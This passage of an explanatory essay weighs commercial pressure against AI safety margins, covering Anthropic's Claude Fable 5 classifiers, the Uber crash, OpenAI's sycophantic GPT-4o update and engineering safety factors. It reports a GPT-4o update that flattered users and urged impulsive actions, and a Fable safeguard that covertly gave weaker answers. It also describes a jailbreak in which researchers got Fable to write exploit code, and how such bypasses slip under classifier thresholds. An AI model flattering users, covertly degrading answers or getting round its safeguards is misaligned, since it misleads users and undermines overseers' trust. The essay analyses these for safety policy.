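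Rasmussen found that before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

He doubted larger margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while somebody keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary visible, and thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. In an AI company, this could mean giving the team that sets the cut-off a current estimate of the miss rate alongside the customer complaints.

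Rasmussen developed the theory largely from accidents, which is a weakness because organisations that drifted a little and stopped, or never drifted at all, don't appear in accident reports. The theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can explain any tightening as the temporary success of a safety campaign.

### What would confirm or refute the theory

A fair test would need a history of a company's settings, the reason for each change, and the miss rate against current attacks. The theory would gain support if companies loosened their settings in small steps between incidents, citing cost or complaints, and the miss rate gradually rose toward the limit. It would also gain support if companies responded to each classifier improvement by loosening the cut-off until misses returned to their old level. Long periods without incidents in which the miss rate stayed well below the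 limit would count against it, as would companies tightening their settings without prompting from an incident or a regulator.

A loosened setting is weak evidence of commercial pressure. A company that launches with strict policies, as OpenAI often does, may measure a risk and find it smaller than it feared, which is a good reason to loosen them. Outsiders who see only the setting can't distinguish this from drift toward the limit. Companies generally publish test results for a particular launch, not a history of their settings and measured risks, so the available evidence comes from individual decisions.

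### The classifiers Anthropic tested and the ones it deployed

The most impressive results in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report came from outside testers' attacks on classifiers that were larger and stricter than the ones it deployed. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

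Suppose determined attackers will spend 25 hours trying to defeat a system, and the tested system takes 50 hours to defeat. Its safety factor is 2. If the smaller, more permissive system takes 30 hours, its safety factor is 1.2. A company that relied on the original test would think its safety margin was much larger than it was.

Anthropic also compared the two generations on attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing, in which it pays people to find jailbreaks. A previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of these attacks, while the release candidate blocked 98.3%. The newer system may therefore have been stronger despite the changes, but the comparison probably overstates its strength because the testers had no chance to adapt their attacks to it.

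Anthropic didn't say why it chose smaller classifiers, but it noted that real-time classifiers face limits on both computing and delay. Cost is therefore a likely reason, though this is an inference. The gap is between a test system and a product, so it isn't an example of the drift in Rasmussen's theory, in which a product gets looser over time.

The same report contains more direct evidence that Anthropic weighs cost against safety. It lists the effect on legitimate users as one factor in how the company responds to a new jailbreak. Anthropic also declined to interpret its safety standard as requiring "extraordinarily restrictive measures that entail disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". A sensible regulator might take the same view, but a company that writes and interprets its own safety limit can respond to cost pressure by adjusting the limit as well as the setting.

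### False alarms and the Uber crash

Investigators have documented a decision to reduce false alarms in much more detail for a self-driving car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

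Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at that point, a feature it called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the car could not avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also chosen not to let the car brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

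Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The investigators thought a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that it reduced safety, particularly when combined with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. A company faces much the same trade-off between false alarms and safety when it sets a classifier's cut-off.

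The delay was not the main cause of the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight contributing. Uber had also removed other protections:

- About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events.
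- It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.
- Its supervisors rarely reviewed the video that would have shown operators using their phones.

Uber had a practical reason for at least the first two decisions. Those decisions and the delay left one distracted person as the last defence, much as Rasmussen's theory would predict.

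The evidence of a commercial motive is weaker. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites press reports that Uber had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects and was rushing to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. The claim about braking came from two anonymous sources. Such a deadline would give Uber a reason to want smoother rides, but neither report shows that it caused the one-second delay.

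### User approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a decision about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in which popularity outweighed doubts about the model's behaviour. The update involved retraining the model rather than changing a deployment setting.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model update released in April 2025 was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the standard tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm this. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

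The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief mistake could affect many people. Within days, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which are a deployment setting, and then restored the previous version. It also committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems of this kind, even when user tests look good.

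OpenAI's explanation does not mention revenue. User approval has commercial value because people who like a product are more likely to keep using it, but the staff may have taken that approval only as a sign of quality. The case does show how people can give a favourable number more weight than a concern that nobody has measured. Teams that set cut-offs face a similar imbalance, because customers complain about false positives, while people who get harmful help have good reason not to report it.

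### Pressure toward strictness

Commercial pressure can also make companies more careful, though in Uber's case only after a death. Eight days after the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. When Uber resumed testing that December, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, having changed its own radar frequency to prevent interference. It also restored the second operator and gradually eliminated the one-second delay.

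A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to put a higher price on each miss, so legal liability can affect its settings before any harm occurs. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company worth $10 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster. Even a perfect court system would make it bear only a tenth of the loss. Governments can also intervene directly, as the US did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

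Business customers create pressure for both stricter and looser safety settings. They have good reason to avoid a supplier whose model might embarrass them, but they also objected to Anthropic's data-retention rule for Fable and Mythos models before Anthropic relaxed it. This is the clearest case from 2026 of customer pressure loosening a safety setting. The loss of protection may be temporary, since Anthropic plans to replace the missing records.

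Other decisions in 2026 went the opposite way. In November OpenAI introduced a model for finding exploitable security flaws (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company initially limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that misuse could make cyberattacks much more powerful. OpenAI gave up sales by doing so, at least for a while. An earlier model combined looser and stricter settings. It complied readily with requests for authorised security research, but only approved users could have it (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

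Companies have also held back whole models. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before releasing it because the model triggered safety protocols. In November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These are release decisions, but they show that companies will sometimes delay a release for safety.

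Evidence about ordinary consumer apps is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that Google tightened the filters in its Gemini app in late August, and reports that the app's store rating then fell from 4.66 to 3.86. Google's release notes did not mention a change to the filters, and users can't easily tell a stricter cut-off from a change in the model. If the complaints are right, a company may tighten its filters without a publicised incident, and customers punish it for doing so.

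### How strong the evidence is

The case for a cost motive is strongest where a company has acknowledged the cost. Amodei's figure shows that classifiers reduce profits, and Anthropic's safeguards report shows that the company considers costs in deciding how much protection its standard requires. The retention decision is stronger evidence, because a setting changed after customers objected. The commercial explanations for Uber's delay, OpenAI's update and Anthropic's smaller classifiers are plausible but inferred.

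None of these cases shows an AI company loosening a filter step by step until it reached its safety limit. That is weak evidence against such drift, since outsiders could rarely see it. Drift is most likely where false positives produce constant complaints, misses go unnoticed, and the harm falls on people who aren't customers. It is less likely where a single failure could be traced to the company and would ruin it.

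## What did Anthropic's published safety margin for Claude Fable 5 show?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that it had deliberately made stricter than it wanted. It called part of that strictness a "safety margin", meaning a band of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. A wider band should normally lower the failure rate, and so widen the margin in the engineering sense, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much in its posts about the model.

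### The launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). Blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

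The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific tasks and well-resourced groups might try to use them for dangerous research.

The 5% figure is hard to convert into a false positive rate because it includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests. If a typical session has 20 requests and each affected session has one block, 0.25% of requests are blocked. The figure can also fall for a bad reason, since biologists who learn that Fable won't answer them may stop asking.

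Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. In another partner's tests, Fable didn't comply with any harmful single-message requests, even when the testers used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. These tests covered all the safeguards together, so they don't show how much the safety margin contributed.

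### Complaints and an apology

Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first, but that the company wanted to make the model generally available "as soon as we could". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed, in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card (its safety documentation), that Fable would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and the day after the launch it apologised and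 said it would make the safeguard visible. Requests that triggered it would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A company may therefore need a wider margin, and block more harmless requests, to get the same protection from a filter that attackers can learn more about.

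Hidden limits also made the model harder for outsiders to measure. WinBuzzer (2026) reported researchers' objection that undisclosed weakening could distort evaluations. Even a visible fallback causes trouble if a tester doesn't record it. Suppose Fable would answer 90% of a set of biology questions correctly and Opus 70%, and that the classifier diverts 80% of the questions to Opus. The measured score is

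0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%,

which describes neither model. A tester who sees the fallback notices can separate the two sets of answers, but still has no Fable answers to the diverted questions. In safety tests, a harmless reply might mean that the classifier worked, that Fable itself declined, or that Opus didn't know the answer. For its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic ran Fable in a mode that blocked requests instead of diverting them, which avoids the problem.

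### The bypass and the withdrawal

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

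The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor because it reached only the safety margin.

As a simplified example of how a margin can limit a bypass, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, clearly harmful ones normally score at least 80, and the company blocks everything from 50 up. The band between 50 and 80 contains mostly harmless requests. An attacker finds a trick that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A request that scored 65 now scores 45 and gets through, but the classifier still blocks a harmful request that scored 85, because it now scores 65. If the company had set the cut-off at 75 to please its customers, the same trick would have let the harmful request through.

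The example assumes that a trick lowers every score by the same modest amount, but real attacks may not work that way. Anthropic also describes narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole class of them. A wide band may do little against an attacker who can get past all of it in one step.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list includes prohibited work such as ransomware and high-risk work such as developing exploits, which professional security testers also do legitimately. The safety margin consists largely of low-risk work that helps defenders more than attackers, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests. It intends to allow debugging and log analysis, but the classifiers also block some of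 those requests as part of the margin.

### Did the bypass reach only the margin?

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Three of them found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and all eight that the company tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have gotten Fable to do with more attempts.

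Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, so the exploit demonstration shows that the bypass went beyond the margin at least once, judged by the type of request. The bypass was minor only if judged by how much the attacker gained. Anthropic does say that a minor jailbreak can sometimes reach ambiguous requests as well as probably harmless ones.

If harm is judged by what an attacker gains, the line between harmful and harmless requests moves as other tools improve. Anthropic built this into a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The scale combines how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, regardless of the other factors. One of Anthropic's examples is the software vulnerability Log4Shell.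 A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. The same result today would rate 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A company that doesn't update its filter can therefore end up blocking more harmless requests than it intended.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. During the withdrawal, the blogger thezvi had argued in *AI #173* that fixing the bypass was impossible without broadly removing the model's ability to code. This was too pessimistic about this one technique, but thezvi was right that the fix would inconvenience ordinary programmers.

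Anthropic said the jailbreak technique had exposed none of the model's unusual abilities. If so, the new classifier added little protection against serious attacks, but it helped get the model back on sale. According to thezvi, the administration had said that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The company therefore responded to a bypass of its safety margin by blocking additional harmless requests, perhaps more to satisfy the government than to reduce the danger. Anthropic also complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Without one, governments may react strongly to a bypass even when the safety margin has limited the harm.

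### What changed in August

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable now answered many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

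The update reduced the safety margin in Anthropic's sense, because the classifier blocked fewer requests that were probably harmless. It may also have brought the failure rate closer to a safety limit, depending on how much the company loosened the cut-off and how much it improved the classifier.

Anthropic says both that the boundary between blocked and allowed requests moved and that the classifier became better at telling harmless biology from research with dangerous uses. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, and retrained it on new data. They then checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The post doesn't give a miss rate for either version of the classifier.

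To tell the two explanations apart, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful test requests. It would also need to loosen the old classifier until it produced as few fallbacks as the new one. The figures below are invented.

| Classifier | Biology fallbacks a day | Harmful test requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Original, loosened | 1,500 | 4.0% |
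| Retrained | 1,500 | 0.7% |

Here better accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Loosening the original classifier would have added 3.5 percentage points to the miss rate, while retraining it added only 0.2. If the retrained classifier had missed 3.8%, almost all of the reduction in fallbacks would have come from letting more harmful requests through, and the announcement would still have contained the same 85% figure.

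Ordinary test requests wouldn't settle the question, because the safety margin is also supposed to catch jailbreaks. Two classifiers can miss the same share of plainly worded harmful requests even if one is much easier to jailbreak. Anthropic would need to have equally skilled testers try to jailbreak both versions for the same number of hours.

Better accuracy probably explains much of the update, but not all of it. Questions about lab results have little to do with weapons research, and a filter that blocks nearly all biology could be made much more accurate. This judgement is based on the kinds of question Anthropic released, and the company can check it better than outsiders can.

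### How much harm did the margin prevent?

Anthropic published four posts about Fable's safeguards between the launch and August. They give the share of sessions affected, the block rate for one technique and the fall in biology fallbacks, but none estimates how much harm the margin prevented. The launch post refers readers to the system card and a risk report for a wider evaluation of the safeguards.

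An estimate would have to cover two benefits. One is stopping the few requests in the band that are harmful. Anthropic could estimate how many there are by asking experts to review a random sample of what the band blocks. If they found two harmful requests among 10,000, the company would be blocking about 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, although a count of two is too small to make that ratio precise. Anthropic could draw the sample from the Fable traffic it retained for 30 days, which it said it would use to find false positives.

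The other benefit is protection against jailbreaks, which Anthropic could measure by testing the same classifier with a narrow band and a wide one. The launch post has a chart of how well models resist an automated attacker that tries to get simple hacking tasks done over 400 turns of conversation, and Fable resists better than earlier models. This supports the claim that Fable was harder to jailbreak, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the margin, because the models and their safeguards also differ in other ways. For example, Opus 4.6 had no classifier blocking cybersecurity requests.

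Even with both measurements, Anthropic would have to judge how much damage each blocked request might have caused, which is very hard for biological weapons because one success could outweigh everything else. A rough range would still have helped, because without one, nobody can tell from the published figures whether a band half as wide would have been nearly as safe, or whether Anthropic's was wide enough.

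### An early launch or unfinished safeguards

Anthropic says the broad biology filter let it release Fable to people outside biology while it worked on a more precise one. It wrote in August that the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months". This is a reasonable defence. A classifier that detects biology is easier to build than one that detects dangerous biology, and it may be just as safe. Programmers got a better model in June, and biologists were no worse off, since they could still use Opus.

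A critic could use the same facts to argue that Anthropic used the margin as a substitute for safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It had made one safeguard invisible because a robust visible one would take longer. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards, which suggests a rush. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to hurry. Goldman notes that it launched Fable just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, although nothing in her report shows that the listing affected the date.

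The critic's case is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. The jailbreak tests in the launch post cover cybersecurity, and neither that post nor the August one gives comparable results for the biology classifier. A crude filter is a good substitute for a precise one only if attackers can't get past it, for example by disguising a biology question. Launching early mostly just inconvenienced biologists if the filter held up, but if it didn't, the launch also left Anthropic without the protection it was counting on.

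The launch suggests that commercial pressure does not always loosen safety settings. Anthropic chose stricter settings because accepting more false positives let it launch sooner. Pressure to loosen them came after the launch, from people whose requests the settings blocked.

### The November pause

By the end of November, Anthropic had decided not to release some newer models until its misuse classifiers improved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused" general release because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches. Amodei disclosed it on 30 November in an essay that also announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks.

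Anthropic's decision suggests that it saw a limit to how far blocking more harmless requests could make up for weaknesses in a classifier. It could have launched the new models with more subjects blocked, but Amodei didn't say in his explanation whether the company considered this. The filter might have had to block so much that few people would want the model, or Anthropic might have doubted that even a very broad filter would withstand determined attackers.

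Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, the highest close since the company's listing on 19 November (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). A rise of that size seems to support Amodei's earlier argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that market-like forces can spread responsible practices through the industry.

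The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak support, because there were other reasons for the shares to rise. The week before, they had fallen below their $83 offer price, and 정 thinks bargain-hunters helped push them up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) shows that the recovery had begun on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared. The wider market also rose on 30 November, amid reports that Anthropic had found a weakness in a form of encryption. Amodei announced the training delay and disclosed the release pause in the same essay, so the share price can't show what investors thought of holding back models until the filters were ready.

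## How do other kinds of engineering calculate the margin they need?

Anthropic hasn't published a calculation of how wide Fable's safety margin needed to be. Engineers who design aircraft, buildings, dikes and nuclear weapons have worked on the same problem for much longer, and they use four main methods.

| Method | What the engineer has to know | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Customary safety factor | How similar designs have fared in service | A fixed ratio of strength to load, such as 1.5 |
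| Reliability index | The average and spread of both load and capacity | A failure probability, or the capacity needed to reach a target |
| Pricing failure | The cost of protection, the loss from a failure, and how fast protection reduces the risk | The failure probability with the lowest total cost |
| Margin compared with uncertainty | Best estimates and their possible errors | A ratio showing whether the margin is larger than the possible error |

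### Aviation's factor of 1.5

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to hold about five times his weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, quotes the letter. By the 1920s American designers generally assumed a safety factor of about 2, meaning that an aircraft should break only at twice the greatest load it was likely to meet.

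Flight tests soon cast doubt on that assumption. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled up so sharply that his aircraft bore 7.8 times its normal weight. Its design strength was 8.5 times its normal weight, so the safety factor in that manoeuvre was only about 1.1. The military later raised the design strength for fighters to 12 times their normal weight.

Around 1930 engineers measured the loads on a fighter's tail in flight and found they reached two-thirds of the design values. The first team to analyse the results assumed that the safety factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second team assumed 1.5 and concluded that the measurements fitted it. Muller and Schmid point out that the data could not show which factor was right.

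The Army Air Corps, the forerunner of the Air Force, applied a safety factor of 1.5 to tails in 1930 and to whole aircraft in 1934. A. Epstein, who wrote some of its structural rules, recalled that aircraft had been flying at two-thirds or more of their design strength without damage, so a lower factor seemed natural. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, because people gave up part of a margin after nothing had gone wrong. But the Air Corps also made the boundary visible by telling pilots not to load an aircraft beyond two-thirds of its design strength.

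US law still requires a safety factor of 1.5 for airliners. The factor allows for loads somewhat above the maximum designers expect, for the extra bending those loads cause, and for parts slightly thinner than the calculations assume. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen write in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that it does not allow for mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak materials or faulty manufacturing. Engineers control those with separate rules and inspections, so anyone who copied the number without the rules would get much less protection.

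NASA's usual safety factor for spacecraft is 1.4. It originated with a booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. The designers paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 for bending. To make up for the lower strength, engineers added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads during ascent. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves 10.5%. They think there are better ways to save weight.

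Zipay and colleagues also describe how a customary safety factor can spread beyond its original use. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a calculated safety factor of 2 was enough to approve changes to military payloads that had already passed strength tests. Payload designers later treated 2 as a general reason to skip testing, which Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable. A large factor doesn't help if the engineer has misunderstood where the load goes.

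The structural engineer Bruce Ellingwood writes in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the US standards agency NIST, that judgement works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly and its users can learn from experience. But judgement doesn't give a failure rate. American building codes once allowed engineers to load steel to 60% of the stress at which it permanently deforms, a safety factor of 5/3, and Ellingwood says nobody knew what risk of failure that implied.

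### The reliability index

Engineers can estimate that risk if they know how much load and capacity vary. Write μ_R and μ_S for the average capacity and load, and σ_R and σ_S for their standard deviations. The reliability index is

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

The numerator is the average gap between capacity and load, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap. An index of 3 means the average structure is three standard deviations from failing. If load and capacity are independent and normally distributed, the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

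Suppose the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Average capacity | Standard deviation of capacity | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 188 | 30 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 131 | 5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

The first two designs have the same safety factor, but the second is about 20 times as likely to fail because its capacity is less predictable. To bring its failure rate back to 0.3%, the engineer has to raise the average capacity to 188. With very consistent steel, an average of only 131 would achieve the same rate. Better quality control is therefore a legitimate way to reduce a safety factor and save money.

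The method is weakest in the tails of the distributions, where failures happen and data are scarce. In 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published the analysis behind a new set of American building rules. The analysis included a version of the index for lognormal distributions, which are skewed and never fall below zero. For an average capacity of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and the same load as before, the normal version gives a failure chance of about four in a million, while the lognormal version gives about one in two million. The results differ by a factor of eight even though the averages and standard deviations are the same. The Bureau's engineers called such probabilities "notional" when the true distributions are unknown, and recommended using them only to compare designs.

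Most structural engineers never calculate β. The people who write building codes do it for them and turn the results into partial factors, which are separate multipliers for each kind of load and material. The 1980 rules multiply a building's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of its occupants and contents by 1.6, because the contents are harder to predict. A floor that carries 50 tonnes of each must therefore support

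1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50 = 140 tonnes.

Codes also multiply the calculated strength by a factor below 1 to allow for weak materials and imperfect formulas. If the factor is 0.9, the floor needs a calculated strength of 140 / 0.9, or about 156 tonnes.

The code writers still had to choose a target for β, and they based it on existing practice. Ellingwood and three colleagues calculated β for typical designs under the existing standards. They found about 3.0 for ordinary loads and snow, and chose 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for those with earthquakes. They then picked partial factors to give roughly those values. The method made safety more even across buildings, but it didn't establish how safe a building ought to be. Using past practice as the target is reasonable when thousands of buildings have stood for decades, but a new technology has no such record.

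Reliability varies widely between designs, even under mature codes. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) checked 810 kinds of design case against the European codes' target reliability index of 3.8, which means a failure chance of about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years. Under the strictest of the three formulas that countries may choose, the average was 3.74, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about a 1 in 120 chance of failure to 1 in 300,000.

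One cause is that the codes use the same factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and the weight of people and goods. When Köhler and colleagues fitted a separate factor to each load, the factor for snow rose to 2.35 and the factor for a building's permanent weight fell from 1.35 to 1.19. These changes roughly halved the scatter in β. The results depend on their assumptions about each load, and they note that nobody has reported higher failure rates in about 20 years of using the codes.

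### Van Dantzig's dikes

A reliability index doesn't show whether extra safety is worth its cost. The Dutch government faced that question after a storm on 1 February 1953 broke through the dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. The mathematician David van Dantzig instead calculated the height that would minimize the combined cost of building the dikes and of future floods.

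Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, started from tide records, which suggested that the yearly probability p of the sea topping a dike of height h falls exponentially:

p(h) = c·e^(−αh).

Here c and α are constants that describe the local tides. Each extra metre of dike costs k, a flood destroys property worth V, and δ is the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. A yearly flood probability of p costs an average of pV a year, and a fund of pV/δ would earn enough interest to pay for it. The government therefore wants to minimise

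kh + pV/δ.

Raising the dike slightly costs k per metre and reduces the expected loss by αpV/δ per metre. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best flood probability:

p* = kδ / (αV).

Van Dantzig's most cautious estimates were 42 million guilders per metre for k, 10 billion guilders for V and 2.6 per metre for α. He set δ, the interest rate minus economic growth, at 2%. These values give a p* of about 0.00003, or one flood in 31,000 years. His full calculation also allowed for the slow sinking of the land and doubled V to cover losses that are hard to price. It gave a height of 6.73 metres, compared with an existing average of 4.25 metres. He thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once, and settled on roughly 6 metres.

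Counting the cost of floods can preserve a safety margin, just as a high enough price on each miss did in the first section. If the law allowed one flood in 1,000 years, floods at that limit would cost an average of 10 million guilders a year, which has a present value of 500 million. Another metre of dike would cost 42 million and save about 460 million, so the government would keep building well past the legal minimum. It would stop at the limit only if the law demanded a standard stricter than one flood in 31,000 years.

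An error in V has a fairly small effect on the height the dike needs, because each extra metre cuts the flood risk about thirteenfold. If the true loss were ten times as large, the best flood probability would be a tenth as high, but the dike would need only another 0.9 metres, at a cost of 37 million guilders. If each metre cut the risk by only a quarter, the same error would require eight more metres.

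Van Dantzig tried to include human lives in his calculation of dike height. Doubling the material losses of 1953 to account for them would have valued each life lost at roughly a million guilders, which he considered far beyond any acceptable norm, yet it would have raised the dike by only about 27 centimetres. A more conventional value would have made hardly any difference to the height. He concluded that the responsible authorities, rather than scientists, had to choose the multiplier.

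If V is unbounded, the formula gives no usable answer, because p* falls to zero and the dike becomes infinitely high. Van Dantzig recognised that a flood might be so large that the country could not recover. He expected the loss to jump sharply at that point, but he could not estimate where the point was or how likely such a flood was. The same difficulty arises for any safeguard against a catastrophe.

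The exponential pattern was based on tide records from 1888 to 1937, and the highest floods also tended to be more frequent than it predicted. When van Dantzig's colleagues analysed one group of dangerous storms separately, they found that the flood probability halved with every 25 centimetres of height instead of every 21. Over two metres, the probability therefore falls by a factor of about 260 instead of 740.

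Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong", although analysts were still using it 50 years later. Van Dantzig's plan restored the same flood probability after each round of building, but the best probability falls over time because a growing economy has more to lose every year. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* therefore recommends keeping the expected yearly loss within a fixed range instead. A company whose AI service doubles its users, or whose models become more capable, would have to tighten its settings to keep its expected losses constant.

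### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

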